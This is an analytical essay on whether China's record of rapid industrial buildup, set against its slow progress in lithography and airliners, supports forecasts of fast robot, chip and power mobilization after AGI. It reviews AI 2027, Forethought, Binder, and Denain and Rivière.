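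Debt would constrain cities first. In the first half of 2026, local governments collected 6.88 trillion yuan in their main budgets and spent 12.21 trillion, according to the finance ministry's half-year report (2026). Transfers from Beijing covered much of the gap. 胡 reports that eastern provinces generally raise more than 60% of what they spend, while many in the center, west and northeast raise less than 30%.

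If Beijing left cities to compete for robot factories, as they once did for solar firms, many would have less to offer than they did then, and the poorest might have to drop out. That would be a problem because northern and western provinces have much of the unused wind and solar power that new factories could run on.

Investment is already weak. Housing investment has halved as a share of the economy, and in late October 2026 Yicai expected infrastructure investment to return to growth only by the end of the year. Low-return projects weaken investment further, because the owner of a factory or railway that earns too little to cover its interest has less to spend on the next one.

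A national program would have more room to borrow. China Economic Review's *Debt and reality* (2026) notes that almost all of the government's debt is domestic and that state banks and other state-controlled bodies hold most of it. Beijing can tell a state bank to renew a loan, which it could not do with a foreign investor. Capital controls, which limit how much money people can move abroad, also help keep savings in Chinese banks even when interest rates are low. In an emergency, the government could order those banks to lend to its chosen projects.

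The central government itself owed only 41.2 trillion yuan at the end of 2025, about 29% of GDP. Global Times' *Here is why China’s debt level won’t limit macro policy space* (2026) also notes that, on the IMF's standard measure, China has less debt relative to GDP than the United States, which owes about 126%, or Japan, which owes more than 200%. Global Times is a state newspaper with a reason to reassure readers, and the IMF measure leaves out much of the debt of local government financing vehicles. Still, Japan's example suggests that a rich country can carry a very large domestic debt for a long time.

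If China borrowed 5% of GDP a year for three years to pay for a mobilization, it would borrow about 7 trillion yuan a year, nearly eight times what it invested in railways in 2025. Ignoring interest and economic growth, this would add 15 percentage points to its debt ratio. The IMF expects the augmented debt ratio to rise by 18 points between 2026 and 2030 even without a mobilization. China could therefore probably finance a short program of this size, though its debt is already high.

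Ordering banks to lend would still reduce what savers earn, and the banks would eventually have to recognize losses on failed projects. Continuum Economics considers small city and rural banks the weakest part of the system, so Beijing might have to rescue some of them. These costs would matter more in a ten-year mobilization than in a two-year one.

Money is a different kind of limit from labor and materials, because a state bank can create a loan in a day but cannot create an experienced engineer or a transformer. New lending can put idle workers and factories to work, but if most are already busy, it mostly raises prices or pulls them away from other projects.

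China had plenty of idle resources in 2026. The IMF's *People's Republic of China* (2026) describes weak domestic demand and downward pressure on prices. Annual housing investment has fallen since 2020 by an amount equal to about 6% of GDP, slightly more than the hypothetical mobilization would cost each year. The housing slump has reduced city revenue, but it has also freed construction workers, cement and steel.

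Those resources would help put up factory buildings, but more lending would do much less to speed up the delivery of machines or the training of technicians to run them.

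## Whether state direction caused the speed, tested on sectors where progress was slow

Forecasters cite China's railways, solar panels, batteries and ships because China built them quickly, so these cases are a poor test of whether state direction caused the speed. Suppose a government backs 20 industries and five of them grow fast. Someone who studies only those five will find state backing every time and may conclude that it causes fast growth, even though the other 15 had the same backing and stayed slow.

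Beijing often increases support for industries that are already growing, which adds to the problem. DiPippo and colleagues call this bias substantial, but they still think industrial policy contributed to China's technological rise, though unevenly.

Made in China 2025 gives a fairer test, because officials chose its industries before they knew the results. The plan, published in 2015, listed semiconductors and aerospace alongside rail equipment, electric vehicles and high-tech ships. USCC finds that China has since met many of the plan's targets, but in late 2026 its chipmakers still relied on foreign lithography machines and its main airliner on foreign engines. The comparison isn't perfect, because China was already building railways and ships on a huge scale when the plan came out.

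### Lithography machines and advanced chips

A lithography machine uses light to transfer a circuit pattern from a mask onto a silicon wafer. Most of these machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The better DUV models, called immersion machines, hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print smaller patterns. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML makes almost all immersion machines and is the only commercial maker of EUV machines.

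China has been trying to build its own photolithography machines since 2002. Most of the dates below come from AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Chipmakers label each generation of chips in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2002 | Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) starts up, with a state contract to develop a DUV machine |
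| 2008 | The government launches a second lithography program after the first falls well short |
| 2011 | SMEE offers its first DUV machine, which it later drops for lack of interest, and builds a 90 nm prototype that hardly sells |
| 2015 | Made in China 2025 makes EUV machines a national goal |
| 2019 | The Netherlands, under US pressure, blocks the sale of an EUV machine to China |
| August 2023 | Two state-owned shareholders set up Shanghai Aishengna |
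| 2025 | A government project completes an EUV prototype; the chipmaker SMIC tests a Chinese 28 nm machine |
| July 2026 | Aishengna starts producing immersion machines |

A lack of money has not been the obstacle. A national chip fund began investing in 2014, and its third round, worth $48 billion, lists lithography as a target. That round alone equals more than half of the estimated subsidies to shipbuilders between 2006 and 2013, although the fund buys stakes in companies instead of giving the money away.

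Aishengna took in teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a startup with links to Huawei, and planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Aishengna had delivered the first five by the end of July. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, so Aishengna's target for 2027 is about 15% of that number.

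Those five machines still need more testing. Analysts at JP Morgan pointed out that a chip factory needs a machine to stay fast and accurate over thousands of production runs, and a few early deliveries can't show that. SMEE said in November 2026 that it was moving its own new machines into volume production, with more than 90% of their key components made in China (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026). The percentage is a poor measure of SMEE's independence, because the missing components may be the hardest ones to make.

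EUV is much further off. China's prototype takes up nearly a whole factory floor and can generate EUV light, but by September 2026 nobody had reported a working chip from it (TrendForce, *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years*, 2026). Its builders used parts from older ASML machines. In October a Shanghai startup showed a separate EUV light source with an output of 15 watts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) estimates that this light source is three to five years from mass production.

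Two forecasts of what comes next use different milestones:

| | UBS, investment bank | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | High-volume production of machines in 2028–2031 | Machines in large-scale use for 7 nm chips in 2032–2038 |
| EUV | Unlikely before about 2036 | Machines in large-scale use for 5 nm chips in 2037–2044 |

UBS compared patents for light sources and lasers and concluded that China is roughly where ASML was in 2004 (TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*). Patents are an indirect guide because a company can patent a design long before it can build it reliably.

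AI Futures Project measured how long earlier toolmakers took and added that time to China's starting dates. For example, the first DUV research machine appeared in 1988, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began using immersion machines to make 7 nm chips in 2018. Adding those 30 years to SMEE's start in 2002 gives 2032. Counting from ASML's first DUV machine in 1991 gives 27 years, and adding those to the date of SMEE's first DUV machine, 2011, gives 2038.

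These forecasts depend almost entirely on ASML's history, which China may not repeat. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its EUV light source before switching to tin, and Chinese engineers already know that tin works. But Chinese suppliers of optics and lasers have much less experience than the German firms ASML relied on. The DUV forecast predates the news about Aishengna, which makes the early end of its range look more likely.

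Lithography takes a long time to develop anywhere, so it is fair to compare China with the companies that developed it first. They took 16 years to go from the first DUV research machine to ASML's first immersion machine in 2004. China took 24 years from SMEE's founding to Aishengna's first deliveries, even though it could buy and study finished machines along the way. However, SMEE started with less, since ASML grew out of an existing project at Philips.

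Chipmaking has gone somewhat better than machine building. SMIC can make 7 nm chips with imported DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times. It has also tried to make 5 nm chips but apparently still loses too many to defects. TSMC reached 7 nm in 2018 and now makes 2 nm chips.

### The C919 airliner

In 2007 the State Council approved a program to build a large airliner. COMAC, the state-owned manufacturer that runs the program, was founded in 2008. COMAC's C919 competes with the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737.

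| Date | Milestone | Years since approval |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | State Council approves the program | 0 |
| May 2017 | First flight | 10 |
| December 2022 | First delivery, to China Eastern Airlines | 16 |
| May 2023 | First commercial flight | 16 |
| August 2026 | First scheduled international flight, from Beijing to Ulaanbaatar | 19 |

For comparison, Airbus launched its larger A350 in 2006 and put it into service about eight years later, in early 2015. Airbus had decades of experience, so this is a demanding standard, but it shows that a new airliner can be developed in less time than the C919 took.

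The C919 now works well in daily service. It had carried more than 8.4 million passengers by October 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's homegrown C919 jet carries over 8.4 mln passengers* (2026). Each plane averaged 3.2 flights a day in the first nine months of the year, compared with 3.7 for the A320 (Global Times, *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level*, 2026).

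COMAC has had more trouble building them in quantity. It had delivered 43 by the end of September 2026, slightly less than one a month since the first delivery. It originally planned to deliver 75 in 2025 alone, but cut that target to 25.

Foreign components are a large part of the reason. The C919 uses engines from CFM International, a joint venture between GE Aerospace of the United States and Safran of France. COMAC's total deliveries, including those of its smaller regional jet, fell 35% in 2026 as trade tensions restricted its supply of Western engines and electronics, according to CAPA's *What's behind COMAC's slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?*.

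Buying engines abroad was still a sensible choice for the C919. If COMAC had waited for a Chinese engine, the plane would probably have carried its first passengers even later. But relying on foreign engines means COMAC cannot raise output quickly on Beijing's orders alone, because another government can withhold them.

### What separates the fast sectors from the slow ones

The table compares the two slow sectors with four fast ones. It leaves out Wuhan's hospitals because they were a single surge, not an industry. The entries are rough judgments, and some could reasonably be reversed.

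| Feature | Rail | Solar | Batteries | Merchant ships | Lithography | Airliners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mature technology to buy or copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Customers tolerate early defects | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Small product that firms can make in huge numbers | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Large market | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
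| A few foreign suppliers could stop production | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Needs skills that are hard to write down | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Market size does not explain why some sectors progressed faster than others, because all six have large markets. Small product size helps explain why solar and batteries grew so fast, but railways and ships are large and also grew quickly. Tolerance for defects fits the pattern better, since a weak solar panel merely produces less electricity. Rail is the exception, because a faulty signal can kill people, as one did at Wenzhou.

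The two features that fit best, mature technology and not depending on a few foreign suppliers, are closely related. The railway ministry could turn Siemens down because it had other sellers. China has no other seller for EUV machines, because ASML has no competitor, and the Dutch government blocks the sale. COMAC is in between, since it can buy engines only while foreign governments allow it.

Skill also matters, but a sector that needs difficult skills can still grow fast if its workers already have them. Battery making takes a lot of practice, as Northvolt's failure showed, and Chinese firms had gained that practice by making phone batteries. China had no similar group of lithography engineers. People who worked on the EUV prototype said it would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. SMIC also became a serious competitor only after it hired Liang Mong Song and other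 engineers who had worked at TSMC and Samsung.

Six sectors are far too few to settle the question. A feature that applied to two of the six at random would match the two slow ones 1 time in 15. With six independent features of this kind, the chance that at least one would match by luck is 34%. It is also easy to choose features that fit when the results are already known.

Comparisons within a single industry are more convincing, because policy, wages and customers stay much the same. Chinese chipmakers have bought large numbers of domestic machines for etching, cleaning and depositing thin layers of material since foreign governments restricted exports. TrendForce reports that the memory-chip maker YMTC got about half its equipment from American suppliers before 2022 and is now moving toward factories that use mostly Chinese machines. Yet *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James,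 2026) finds lithography stuck at about five machines a year. The same government wanted all of these machines, so the difference probably comes from how hard each one is to make.

Chinese companies also tried for decades to break into the world car market with combustion engines, and failed. Noahpinion's *Where China is beating the world* argues that older carmakers had built engine-making skills that rivals could not easily copy, whereas electric motors are simpler and were new to everyone. China's car exports more than quadrupled in the few years after 2020. Some of that growth came from Russia, where sanctions had driven out other brands, and many of the electric cars China exported to Europe were Teslas or European models.

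Easy access to foreign machines can also slow a domestic industry down. China imported about 180 DUV lithography machines between 2021 and 2024, and a chipmaker that could get one from ASML had little reason to risk its wafers on a Chinese machine. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had ever dared to run a domestic one in its factory. Toolmakers need their machines to be used in factories to find and fix faults, so the Chinese toolmaker SMEE missed years of learning.

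Export controls have since given Chinese chipmakers a reason to help. Chinese lithography may therefore progress faster in the next ten years than in the last 20, and a forecast that extended SMEE's record would probably be too pessimistic. But the controls also deny Chinese engineers parts and advanced tools they could learn from, so the overall effect on the pace is uncertain.

### "Breakneck" and its critics

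The technology analyst Dan Wang offers a broader explanation of China's speed in *Breakneck* (2025). He describes China as an "engineering state" that tries to build its way out of every problem, and the United States as a "lawyerly society" that uses procedure to stop things. He also criticizes the engineering state, with chapters on the one-child policy and the zero-Covid lockdowns, under which officials treated people as quantities to manage.

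Several reviewers admire Wang's account of China but find his account of America weak. The Revolving Door Project calls his explanation of lawyerly America "paper thin", and City Journal asks whether he knows America as well as he knows China. Project Syndicate's *Lawless State Capitalism Is No Answer to China’s Rise* (2025) calls the choice between engineers and lawyers a false dichotomy, because American capitalism depends on law. It adds that Americans worried about Japan in the same way 40 years ago.

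The most detailed criticism is Wu's *Engineers, Lawyers, and the Costs of ‘Building’* (2025). Wu points out that engineers made up 70% of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, in 2002, but only 20% in 2017 and 33% in 2022. China's solar installations more than doubled in 2023, long after engineers had lost their majority. Wang could reply that an engineering state is a way of thinking that outlasts any group of leaders, but that would make the idea harder to test.

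Wu attributes China's speed to the way it handles land, finance and authority. In China, people who object to the compensation for their land have little chance in court, whereas the United States gives more people the power to block a project. Both countries also vary a great deal internally. Some American states approve projects much faster than others, and some Chinese cities are reluctant to take on the cost of building.

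Wu's account is more useful for forecasting because a forecaster can check its factors, such as who controls the land and who will lend. Wang's contrast better explains why China built a rail network while California struggled with one line, but it cannot explain why China was fast at railways and slow at lithography, because the same state ran both. The countries that lead in airliners and lithography, including the United States, France and the Netherlands, also all have powerful courts and many lawyers.

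### Scale, wages and competition

If state direction does not explain the differences between sectors, perhaps it mattered less than the things China already had, including a huge home market, cheap labor and fierce competition. USCC, however, attributes the early success of Chinese firms largely to subsidies, state coordination and other practices that let them undercut foreign competitors. It also notes that because China backed all its core manufacturing industries at once, it could benefit from occasional successes even when many results were mixed.

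Low wages clearly helped, above all in shipbuilding, but they cannot be the main explanation. Many countries had lower wages than China, and none of them built a comparable solar or battery industry. COMAC and SMEE could also hire Chinese workers, yet they progressed slowly. Wages matter most when a product is already well understood and companies compete on price.

Scale is a more plausible explanation for the speed, but it is not separate from state direction. Rail suppliers could count on a long series of orders, and electric carmakers could count on demand from millions of Chinese households that had never owned a car. The state helped create both markets by planning the rail network and subsidizing car buyers.

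In most of the cases, sectors with more competition moved faster. Hundreds of firms entered solar, batteries and shipbuilding, while lithography relied mainly on SMEE for about 20 years and COMAC is still the only firm in the large-airliner program. Rail is the exception, since it had a single buyer and still moved very fast. The difficulty of the slow sectors may also have limited competition, since very few firms can attempt to build an airliner or a lithography machine.

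In a 2026 analysis cited by DiPippo and colleagues, the OECD found that subsidies explained about 60% of the gains in world market share by expanding Chinese firms, compared with 22% for expanding firms worldwide. The subsidies did not significantly raise productivity or profits. On these figures, state support did much to help Chinese firms win customers, but about 40% of their gains came from something else. The estimate also has a selection problem, because the OECD looked at firms that were growing.

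Research on individual firms is less favorable to the state. A study of Chinese companies for the US National Bureau of Economic Research found that more productive firms were less likely to receive subsidies. Subsidized firms often hired more people without becoming more efficient. Officials therefore probably didn't speed up these industries by picking the best companies.

DiPippo and colleagues conclude that the state helped most once a technology was commercially viable, by making financing easier to get and helping firms reach a large scale sooner. This fits the fast sectors well, including rail, where the ministry started from foreign trains that already worked.

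Beijing is now relying more on direct orders in the sectors where it lags. Its plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for "extraordinary measures" in integrated circuits and other key technologies, and Aishengna brings together engineers from firms that used to work separately. Combining the teams could end wasteful duplication but leaves fewer independent attempts if one design fails. Whether Aishengna can make 20 machines in 2027, and whether chipmakers then use them for everyday production, will test state direction better than another year of solar growth.

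## The argument from China's record to rapid mobilization after AGI

The best-known forecasts of very fast industrial growth after AGI make little use of China's building record. Most take their growth rates from American statistics, the Second World War or the output of a typical factory. Some give China an advantage because it already has more factories and robots, but they rarely explain how it got them. Anyone who wants to use China's railways or solar panels as evidence therefore has to make that argument themselves.

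### What the forecasts assume

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which the United States and China race to develop AI, and AI surpasses people at every cognitive task by December 2027. In the ending where the race continues, both countries open special economic zones for new factories in 2028. AI acts as the central planner, governments waive bureaucratic rules, and workers take instructions from the AI through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones make a million robots a month. The zones' economy would double in about a year without outside trade, and trade with the rest of the world makes it grow even faster.

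The scenario supports this pace mainly with wartime conversions of car factories and the observation that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. China appears only as an example of a country whose economy has doubled in under a decade, a much slower pace than the scenario's.

The million robots a month are hard to judge because *AI 2027* does not say what kinds they are. In 2025 the world made about 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones, according to Denain and Rivière, or about four million a month in total. But it made only about 16,000 humanoid robots. If the million a month were all humanoids, production would have to double about every four and a half months from 2025 to the end of 2028.

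Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, later wrote *A 2032 Takeoff Story* over three Sundays. It has two endings. If AI improves very quickly once it can do all coding, the United States wins because it starts with more chips. If it improves more slowly, China wins by out-building the United States. China's stock of robots grows from about two million in 2024 to 200 million in 2032, and the robots help build chip factories. After China develops superintelligence in 2035, its robot economy doubles every month.

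In Dean's story, the number of robots doubles every 1.2 years until 2032. China's solar capacity doubled every two and a half years from 2017 to 2025, when solar was already a large industry there. Robots would therefore have to grow about twice as fast as solar did at a comparable stage.

Researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, expect growth in three stages (*The Industrial Explosion*, 2025). First, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Then robots take over manual work and build more robots, doubling their number in about a year. Much later, very small machines might double their number in days or weeks. The one-year estimate is based on US manufacturers, which in 2022 added value equal to about half of their physical capital. At that rate they would need about two years to reproduce their capital, and the researchers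 expect AI management to shorten that time.

In the Forethought episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether such a government could lose the race to AGI but still dominate industry. Another Forethought episode is about whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth.

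The most detailed growth estimate is by Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. It uses American input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If nobody consumes anything and every industry grows at the same rate g, the tables must satisfy:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of each industry's yearly output. A gives the materials and services that industries use up, D gives the equipment they have to replace, and B gives the buildings and machines they need for each unit of output. The largest g that balances the equation is the fastest the economy could grow. Binder's longer study, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, puts this rate at 0.79 a year if plants run around the clock, which is a doubling time of 0.88 years. With ordinary operating hours, the doubling time is 1.2 years.

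A real economy would start much more slowly, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder expects total production to take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. The study's only evidence from China is Tesla's Shanghai factory, cited as an example of quick construction.

Denain and Rivière rely on China's record the most. They use Chinese factory construction times and expect Chinese suppliers to expand production of robot parts as they did in solar and batteries. They also make the most cautious assumptions, with human managers in charge and no robots building robots. If demand for robots soared at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making a million a month by the end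 of 2028 would mean 12 million a year, which is above their plausible range and two years earlier.

### The argument step by step

An argument from China's record to a fast mobilization needs four premises:

1. China built its railways and its solar, battery and shipbuilding industries fast.
2. The causes of that speed would still operate after AGI.
3. They would also work for robots, chips, power and weapons.
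4. AGI would shorten the delays that remain.

If all four premises are true, China could probably mobilize fast. But if each premise has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is only 41%. Even if a premise is false, China might still mobilize fast for other reasons, such as a wartime emergency.

### Did China build fast enough?

The table compares China's record with the forecasts. The solar figure for 2010–2025 and the battery figure for 2026 are calculated here from output figures given earlier.

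| Industry or forecast | What doubles | Period | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed rail | Network length (stock) | 2008–2013 | 1.4 |
| | | 2020–2025 | 11 |
| Solar | Capacity added per year | 2010–2025 | 1.6 |
| | | 2023–2025 | 3.7 |
| | Installed capacity (stock) | 2009–2025 | 1.0 |
| | | Year to October 2026 | 4.6 |
| Batteries | Yearly output | 2021–2024 | 1.6 |
| | | First nine months of 2026 | 1.4 |
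| Merchant ships | Yearly output | 2005–2011 | 2.2 |
| | | 2022–2025 | 6.0 |
| | | First nine months of 2026 | 1.7 |
| *AI 2027* | Output of the robot zones | From 2028 | about 1 |
| Forethought | Number of robots | Once robots do all manual work | about 1 |
| Binder | Physical output of the whole economy | Once production has shifted toward machinery | about 1 |

China's fastest-growing industries have come close to doubling their annual output every year. Solar did so for short periods, but none of these industries sustained annual doubling for a decade.

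The comparison also makes the forecasts look more plausible than it should, because a single industry can grow by drawing on the rest of the economy. Solar firms bought steel, glass and electricity from an economy far larger than their industry, and hired workers who had trained elsewhere. For a whole economy to double, its steel mills, power stations and machine-tool makers have to double too. China's whole economy has never come close to doubling in a year.

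But a mobilization might not need that. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world would need about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff to make 10 million humanoids a year. China could find that many people without much effect on the rest of its economy. Its record therefore makes a yearly doubling of robot production believable for several years, but is much weaker evidence for a yearly doubling of everything.

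Wartime examples are better evidence for speed. After the United States mobilized in the Second World War, its output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year, doubling about every eight months. Its output of tanks grew 4.5-fold a year, doubling about every six months. Both increases depended heavily on existing factories that could switch products. Synthetic rubber had no such factories, and the government needed four years to build the industry.

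### Would the same causes still operate?

Several causes of the earlier booms have weakened. Land sales bring cities much less money, the Party is discouraging the pursuit of headline growth, and officials now restrict new battery factories. China's leaders also may not want to mobilize around AGI. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* argues that Beijing has not settled on a single approach to AI. Perhaps the most influential Chinese view is that AI, like electricity, is valuable because it has many practical uses. That view's best-known advocate thinks AGI is decades or centuries away.

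Chinese governments are nevertheless already using the old methods to promote robots. *Embodied AI*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer 2025), describes how provinces each back the parts of the industry where they already have strong firms. Guangdong and Zhejiang favor complete humanoids, Shanghai components, and Hubei smart vehicles. The city of Beijing has set up a 100-billion-yuan fund for AI and robotics. According to *American Affairs*, provinces usually have to commit their own money to get a share of the national AI fund, which gives their officials a reason to show results.

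Robots do not yet seem to have support on the scale that shipbuilding did. Beijing's fund comes to less than 7 billion yuan a year over its 15-year life, while estimated subsidies to shipbuilders averaged 78 billion a year between 2006 and 2013. But this is one city's fund, and only part of the total support for robots.

Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer warn that provinces could duplicate each other's work and build too much, as they did in electric vehicles. Some excess capacity would be useful in a mobilization. The government's campaign against overcapacity could therefore leave China with fewer spare robot factories when it wants them, although the government could lift its restrictions much faster than firms could build the plants.

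AI planning could also replace one of the causes, competition between firms. Hundreds of rival firms built China's solar and battery industries, whereas the zones in *AI 2027* have a single planner. A listener to Forethought's podcast objected that even a superintelligent planner might struggle to learn what people want and how much they would need to be paid to do a given job, information that normally comes from prices. This seems a bigger problem for consumer goods than for a weapons program, where the government is the customer and knows roughly what it wants.

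Beijing could probably restore those causes of rapid building that depend on its own orders and lending. City governments' enthusiasm for new industries would be harder to bring back, because it depended on land income they no longer have.

### Robots, power, weapons and chips

China's slow progress with airliners and lithography machines is the main reason to doubt that its methods work for every product, so each of the four products has to be compared with the precedent it most resembles.

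Making robots looks more like making batteries than making airliners. The part in shortest supply is the precision reducer, a gearbox that lets a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. A humanoid typically needs 20 to 40 of them. According to Denain and Rivière, the world makes enough of the two scarcest kinds for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry gets any.

Reducers are difficult to make, but they don't need the clean rooms or nanometer precision of a chip factory. Chinese suppliers are already taking business from Japanese ones by investing heavily and accepting lower profits. They also work close to the robot makers, so they can test new designs quickly. Chinese firms have cut the price of four-legged robots by over 90% relative to the American pioneer Boston Dynamics. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold by 2030.

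The evidence on power is mixed. China had about 4,160 GW of generating capacity in October 2026. To double it in four years, the pace Binder gives for electricity, China would have to add 1,040 GW a year, more than three times the most solar capacity it has added in a year. Its module factories could make almost that many panels if they all ran at full output. But doubling capacity with solar would not double the supply of electricity, and China would also need many more power lines.

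Drones are the weapons whose production is easiest to expand, while warships would be much slower to add. During the war in Ukraine, production of small drones that pilots steer by video began in workshops rather than purpose-built factories and passed two million a year. The Chinese military is also interested in robots that can make their own decisions in battle. Its official newspaper, which Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer cite, expresses hope that these robots will withstand electronic jamming better than today's remotely controlled systems.

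A larger arsenal might not bring victory either. One reader of Dean's story argued that the weaker side could deter an attack with nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, however many factories its rival had. The reader's example was North Korea, which in 1994 could discourage an American attack by threatening Seoul with artillery, long enough to develop nuclear weapons. This is a good reason to doubt that the faster builder would dominate the world, but it does not show that China would build slowly.

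The argument is weakest for chips. The most advanced ones need lithography machines that China still cannot make, and neither cheap land nor a thousand competing firms would quickly change that. Dean assumed that China would develop lithography twice as fast as ASML had and would mass-produce advanced chips with its own EUV machines by early 2031. After talking to experts, he now puts the chance of progress that fast at only about 30%.

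### How much time could AGI save?

One slow task can hold up an otherwise fast process. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, the private sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Better machines for already automated tasks would have helped little, because the other tasks would have held production back.

Binder replies that AGI would free workers to do whatever tasks remained. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. This is partly compatible with Jones and Tonetti's finding that most growth comes from automating more tasks, since AGI would automate a great many at once. But the reply concerns shortages of labor, and some delays have other causes, such as trial runs, which would not speed up in proportion to the number of workers.

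To see where the delays are, suppose a Chinese firm decides to build a factory that makes 500,000 humanoid robots a year. By Denain and Rivière's figures, it would be about the size of Tesla's factory in Texas and would take about 2,000 people to build. The times below are assumptions. Those without AGI match the slower end of the usual range for Chinese factories, and those with AGI match the slower end of the best cases.

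| Stage | Without AGI (months) | With AGI (months) | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time: design, permits and loans | 8 | 2 | Officials and lenders have to decide |
| Construction time: until the machines arrive | 9 | 7 | Toolmakers have to build them |
| Construction time: installing and testing the line | 3 | 2 | Engineers have to make and check trial parts |
| Ramp-up time | 12 | 6 | Faults appear only in production, and workers need practice |
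| Decision-to-output time | 32 | 17 | |

In this example, AGI saves 15 months, and 12 of them come before ground-breaking or after the first robot. Design is the easiest stage to shorten because it is mostly work on computers. AGI could also prepare permit applications in hours, though officials would still have to approve them. China would gain less than the United States from waiving permit requirements, because its factories already get permits quickly.

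Constructing the building faster would save no time here, because the shell takes perhaps six months and goes up while the firm waits for its machines. That wait also covers the four weeks or so that concrete normally takes to reach its design strength. Better schedules and round-the-clock crews would help only if the machines arrived sooner too.

AGI could help a good deal with ramp-up. Forethought suggests that workers could wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch and advise them as they work. With such help, Northvolt might have learned much faster how to make good batteries. AI could also look for the causes of faults in data from every machine on the line, but it would still have to wait for the line to make enough parts to reveal those causes.

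A shortage of machine tools could undo most of the time AGI saves. If AGI made robot factories extremely profitable, hundreds of firms would order the same machines at once. If the wait for machines then grew from seven months to 18, the whole project would take 28 months with AGI, only four fewer than without it. Binder also expects investors to bid against each other for machinery and says machine tools are already in short supply.

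The finished factory would also face a shortage of parts. At full output, it would use as many reducers of the two scarcest kinds as the world makes today, leaving none for a second factory. AGI could not make grinding machines cut metal much faster, but it could design robots that need fewer reducers. Simple grippers can already do some precise work with good enough software, and many factory robots do not need legs. But Tesla's latest humanoid has about 50 actuators (motor units that move the joints) in each hand, and if other firms copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple.

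*The AI Industrial Explosion* argues in its third part that firms would eventually redesign production itself, because today's methods suit a world where labor is expensive and people have to be in the building. Cheap, disposable infrastructure would also make sense in a fast-growing economy, a point Binder discusses in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*. China built the Leishenshan hospital quickly partly because it didn't need to last. Both changes would take time to develop, so they would help later factories more than the first ones.

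Once growth is under way, faster construction raises the growth rate only modestly. Builders buy materials gradually, so each dollar of materials sits unused for about half the construction time on average. Factories usually take roughly one year to build in China and two in the West, so the average waits are about six months and a year. Binder's model gives growth rates of 0.68 a year for the shorter wait and 0.60 for the longer one, if equipment arrives without delay.

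After five years, the economy with faster construction would be 30 times its original size and the other 20 times. China would have an advantage of about 50%, which a rival could match by starting eight months earlier. Binder estimates that a country that started two years earlier would have about four times the output. When each country gets AGI and decides to use it could therefore matter more than how fast its contractors build.

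### If AGI arrives in 2027

Some forecasters expect AGI very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. This is the point at which an AI company would rather keep its AI researchers than employ the best human ones. The forecast followed an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

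An AI that can do research can't necessarily do factory work. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since some remote jobs require spatial reasoning and real-time control. Forethought agrees that AI would go on to do physical work but expects this to start later, partly because companies have much less data on physical tasks.

Suppose AGI arrived in late 2027 and China broke ground on new robot factories in January 2028. At China's fastest pace, the first robots would come out between July and October 2028, and full output would take months longer. In the first year China would therefore have to rely almost entirely on plants that already exist or that firms are building now.

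China would have many idle solar factories to draw on, but its good battery lines and shipyards are busy. Denain and Rivière expect the world to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027. Even if production then doubled twice, it would be under a million a year. For a year with so few robots, the surge that built Wuhan's hospitals is a better precedent than the growth of solar.

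An early AGI would also weaken the case that China would out-build the United States. In Dean's story, AI does not take over all coding until 2033, which gives China several more years to expand its robot and chip industries. If AGI arrives in 2027, China would start with far fewer robots and far less advanced lithography than Dean imagined.

But forecasts of the date have changed quickly. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. A Chinese planner would have good reason to prepare for AGI to arrive early, but not to assume that it will.

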